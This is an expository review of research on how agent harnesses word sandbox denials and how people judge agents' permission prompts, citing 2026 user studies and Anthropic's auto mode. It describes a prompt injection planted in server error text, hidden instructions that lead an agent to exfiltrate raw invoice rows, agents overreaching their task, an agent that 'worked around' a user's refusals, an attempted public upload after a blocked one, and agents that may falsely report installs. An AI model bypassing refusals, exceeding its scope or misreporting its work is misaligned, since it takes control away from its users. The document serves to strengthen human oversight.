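Both models had stopped correctly every time in the short scenarios, where they saw the ordinary error and had nothing else to do. In the coding tasks, they had a file to produce and tests to pass. Short scenarios may make agents look more honest about refusals than they are in real work, so tests of a denial message should include tasks that the refusal makes impossible.

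The added message told the agents to report the problem, so it isn't surprising that they did. The experiment can't separate the effect of this instruction from the effects of repeating the error and placing it in a user message. A harness can easily do all three, but placing the error in a user message is risky because models tend to give user messages more authority than tool output. The server writes the text of a 403, so a hostile server could put instructions there, and the software would copy them into the user message. Woo and colleagues point out this risk but didn't test it. A harness could reduce the risk by writing the message from its own record of the refusal and leaving the server's text in the tool output.

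The advice to stop also doesn't suit many denials. Stopping was always right in this experiment because the service was the only source of the data. In Boundary-Bench, an allowed host usually had what the agent needed, and an agent that stopped at its first 403 would have abandoned tasks it could have finished.

The software chooses its advice by searching the error for words such as "Forbidden", which don't show whether there is another route. It often can't even identify the kind of failure. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it attached the right advice to 30% of explicit errors, the wrong advice to 4% and none to the rest. Agents did 17 to 19 points better when the advice came from a program that had exact information about what had failed. A harness has that information when its own sandbox refuses something, so it doesn't have to infer the cause from the error text.

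Even the 12 good reports may not have contained enough information for a decision. A report counted if it mentioned the access problem, even if it didn't identify the service or say that a token was missing, so "I got a 403 error and could not fetch the data" would have passed. None of these studies measured whether an agent passes on the operation, the target, the subject and the missing authority when the denial includes them.

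### A denial written for the agent

In the npm example, an invented message to the agent might read:

```
The sandbox refused npm's connection to registry.npmjs.org, port 443.
The host is not in the user's allowed domains.
Running the same command again will not help.
Permitted alternative: the company's registry, npm.example.com.
If the package is not there, stop and tell the user which host the
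sandbox refused. Do not report the package as installed.
```

The first two lines contain the facts the agent should pass on. The third line matters because some models kept trying after an error that gave no advice. Boundary-Bench's agents had to search for the kind of information in the fourth line. A harness can include that line only if somebody has recorded an alternative. Otherwise, the message should go straight to the advice to stop. The message could also explain how to change npm's settings to use the company's registry, which the agent may need to do.

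The agent may not give the honest report requested in the last line, so the harness should also show the person its own record of the refusal. If the agent claimed to have installed the date library from the public registry, the person would see that the sandbox had blocked the connection.

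## How people decide on agents' permission requests

Even when an agent or harness reports a refusal accurately, a person still has to read the report and decide what to do. Several 2026 studies of people who oversee agents are more relevant to this than the server experiments, but they mostly cover approval prompts, not denials.

### What practitioners say they read

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permission requests. (The other eight had never noticed an agent asking.)

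| What respondents say they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Focus on the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so people evidently chose several answers. The answers are all self-reported and not entirely consistent. In another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half say they read the requests carefully. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher.

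People can also be wrong about how careful they are. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. When the defect passed the available checks, participants often missed it and remained highly confident. They readily noticed faulty code when they saw a check fail. A denial is also a visible failure, so people may examine it more closely than a routine approval prompt, but the study didn't test this.

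If the survey is roughly right, many people look at only one or two parts of a request. When the sandbox has blocked an installation, someone who reads only the command will see `npm install`, which looks harmless, and miss the more important detail, the refused host.

### What changes their answer

Salerno and colleagues also found that limiting the scope of a request made most people more willing to grant it. Clear bounds made 81.3% of participants more likely to grant access, and an isolated environment did so for 82.2%.

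Risk also matters, but people may judge it by the operation and overlook the target. Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access. Yet 61.7% would never let an agent have sensitive data, and reading a private key is enough to expose it. A prompt therefore has to show both the operation and its target.

Whether a request fits the task is harder for a permission system to judge. Two thirds of respondents (67.3%) were less likely to grant a request that didn't match what they had asked for. An agent can also exceed its task without triggering a refusal. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it also changed others. A harness could help people judge whether a request fits by quoting their instruction next to the requested operation.

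Finally, people consider whether they could undo the action. 69.2% of participants were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, and one interviewee relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether an action is reversible and how to reverse it. For project files, a harness could often determine this by checking Git for a saved copy. Approving a connection can also be irreversible, because nobody can recall data that a program has already sent.

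### Seven actions the user had not asked for

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) observed people's decisions instead of asking about them. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

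Participants worked under one of three permission systems:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people decided on ten actions that a language model had flagged, including all seven cases of overreach. The other eight ran automatically.
- 35 people first wrote their own rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. They got a prompt only where their rule was "ask".

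Each prompt described the action in plain language, along with any relevant data, recipient or amount, and offered buttons to allow or deny it. The tool's technical name was behind an icon. The prompt didn't indicate whether the action was part of the task.

This table shows how often people approved each kind of overreach when they got a prompt:

| Action | Every action | Flagged actions | Own rules |
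|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
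| All prompts for overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Only the participants who set their own rules approved most of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to a prompt. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants approved 133 in a prompt, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

Two problems weaken the comparison between the groups. People with a "never" rule got no prompt for the actions it covered, so the last column omits some of the strictest decisions. Yan also recruited 19 of the 35 people later and put them all in this group, so the assignment was only partly random. However, when all overreach actions are counted, with or without a prompt, the system with user-written rules still blocked about 20 percentage points less than per-action approval did. The result was similar among the randomly assigned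 participants.

Approving an action outside the task is sometimes reasonable. Many people would be glad if an assistant called the airport, for example, and excluding that action lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%. But some approvals contradicted what participants had told Yan about similar actions before the simulated day. In the third group, participants who had answered "never" later got a prompt for such an action in 56 cases, and approved it in 24. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or cared less because no real money or data was at stake.

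The people who approved every action individually took about eight seconds per decision and used the information in the prompts. They allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. A clear description of the operation and target was enough for them to stop most of the overreach, but they still allowed 40.3% of it.

### An experiment that varied the prompt

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more information helps. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so the only problem is the file's contents.

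The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, and refusing was the right answer in half of them.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
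| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For the invoices, the last version stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the approved auditor. The person still had to compare these details with the restriction because the version didn't label them a violation.

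The difference between the shortest and fullest prompts is unlikely to be due to chance, even after accounting for each person making six of the unsafe decisions. The effects of the smaller steps between them are less certain. The 95% interval for the effect of adding the combined statement runs from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media, and the paper doesn't report whether they were randomly assigned to the four versions.

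The second version is closest to a prompt that names the operation and target. The third adds the user's restriction, which people need to judge whether the action fits the task. Both additions seem to have helped, but the third version also added the log, so we can't tell whether the restriction, the log, or both mattered. With the fullest prompt, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

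This experiment studied approval prompts. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have shown people who oversee agents different denial messages for the same refusal, or changed only the wording of a permission request. The best evidence on denials still comes from the administrators who saw SECLOG's messages.

### What current products show

Many current prompts resemble Hossain and colleagues' two shortest versions. Wang, Li and Tian reviewed 21 production agents as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) and found that 15 ask for approval while they work. By default, Manus asks little more than whether to allow the action. Claude Code shows the raw command. GitHub Copilot's agent mode starts with a summary that the person can expand.

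A raw command can be precise and still not tell a person what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. The paper found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of the 290 reports it analyzed.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June and found that the labels on permission settings could be misleading:

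- The Claude chatbot offers "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, had a prompt implying that permission to delete files would end when the user started a new task. The old session kept the permission if the user reopened it.
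- ChatGPT asked for approval of every action that its permission settings covered. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings and opened Gmail without asking.
- Codex had a clearly labelled setting that lets a language model review requests instead of the person. It was off by default, but when switched on, it applied to every tool in the session.

These products change quickly, so some of this behavior may already be different. In the first two cases, and in the attack that Zed guards against, the agent could do more than the on-screen text showed.

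### Why a 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, according to a figure Salerno and colleagues cite from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. That page doesn't give the number of users or prompts the figure covers. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. A newer Anthropic page, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the approval rate at 97%.

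A careful person would also approve most requests if most were safe. Let b be the share of requests that a person ought to refuse, d the share of those that they do refuse, and f the share of good requests that they refuse by mistake. The approval rate is then

A = 1 − bd − (1 − b)f

A person's approval rate alone doesn't show whether they refuse the right requests. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. Someone who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of requests, and so does someone who refuses 30 at random, but the second person lets through about 29 of the 30 bad ones.

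Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, and takes this as a sign that users scrutinize plans more. That may be true, but a person can also reject a reasonable plan because they want a different one, and there is less to improve in an individual request, such as a command that runs the tests.

A better test is to plant a bad request and count how many people refuse it, which measures d directly. In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

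This is much stronger evidence of carelessness than the 93%, though it has weaknesses. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in place of the person. (Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.) The article doesn't show the commands or the prompts, so it's hard to judge how obvious the danger was.

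Approval fatigue can't explain most of the result either, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Fatigue may partly explain the later drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who approved quickly from the start.

People did better in the other two experiments. They approved 55% of unsafe requests with Hossain and colleagues' shortest prompt, and 40% of overreaching actions in Yan's experiment when they reviewed every action. One possible reason is that bad requests were common, making up half of the requests in one experiment and seven of 18 in the other, while Anthropic's testers saw only one. Dangerous requests are probably rare in normal work too, so Anthropic's result may be more realistic for routine prompts.

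### If nobody reads the details

These results support the objection that detailed messages can't help people who don't read them. More text might even make people read less. Detail also takes time. Hossain and colleagues' participants needed about 22 seconds longer for the version with the log than for the shortest one, which would add up to about 37 minutes a day at 100 prompts a day.

One approach is to ask people less often, so that they have time for the remaining requests. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. Since August 14, 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and Team plans. The mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

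Asking people less often shifts some decisions to software that also makes mistakes. In an earlier test by Anthropic, auto mode let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used 205 people's answers about imagined situations to predict what data they would share, and got 85.1% of the decisions right. Salerno and colleagues warn that software that learns from tired people's approvals could repeat their mistakes.

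Showing people fewer permission requests doesn't necessarily make them stricter. In Yan's experiment, people who decided on ten actions approved slightly more of the overreaching ones than people who decided on all 18. Ten or 18 requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so cutting hundreds of requests might still help.

Another option is to put the decisive fact first, where someone who skims will see it. For the blocked installation, that would be the refused host, or that the agent wants access to every host when the sandbox refused only one. Hossain and colleagues' combined statement similarly placed the conclusion directly above the buttons. People decided about five seconds faster than with the log and may have made fewer mistakes. The experiment didn't vary the order of the facts alone, so putting the decisive one first is plausible but untested advice.

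The remaining detail, such as the process number or the full log, can go behind a link, as in Copilot's expandable prompts. Anything that would change the decision can't, because people have to suspect a problem before they look for more. Salerno and colleagues found that 57.9% of their respondents wanted lasting records of what an agent had done. A record is useful for checking afterwards even if nobody opens it during the task.

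The objection is probably weaker for denials than for routine approval prompts, because a developer whose installation has just failed has a reason to find out why, as the server administrators did. That advantage could disappear if the harness interrupts the person for every blocked operation, including harmless attempts to open the terminal.

### Refusing one action or a whole approach

A person who refuses a request may mean to rule out only that operation or anything that would achieve the same result. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several of Codex's requests while debugging with it. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that it had "worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do", and couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits they had set.

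People often want an agent to find another way when its first attempt fails. When auto mode blocks an action, it instructs the agent to look for a safer alternative but not to bypass the block. The agent then has to judge whether its next attempt is a safer alternative or a bypass. In one case at Anthropic, an agent tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

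Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people choose how far a refusal extends. For the npm installation, an invented prompt might look like this:

```
The sandbox refused npm's connection to registry.npmjs.org.
Your request was: "Add date formatting to the shop."

[Allow this host once]
[Refuse this host]         The agent may get the library elsewhere.
[Refuse any new library]   The agent must use what the project has.
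```

A developer who distrusts the registry would choose the second option, and one who doesn't want more outside code in the shop would choose the third. With an ordinary "Deny" button, both would give the same answer, and the agent might respond by downloading the library from GitHub.

The sandbox can enforce the second option by keeping the host off its allowed list. It can't fully enforce the third, because the agent could copy the library's code from an allowed website into a new file, and both the connection and the write would be permitted. The harness would have to pass the broader refusal to the agent as an instruction and check later actions against it. Auto mode's reviewer could do some of this checking because it reads the user's messages along with the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations from what the reviewer reads so that they can't persuade it,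 but people who see an agent-written reason in a prompt can still be persuaded by it.
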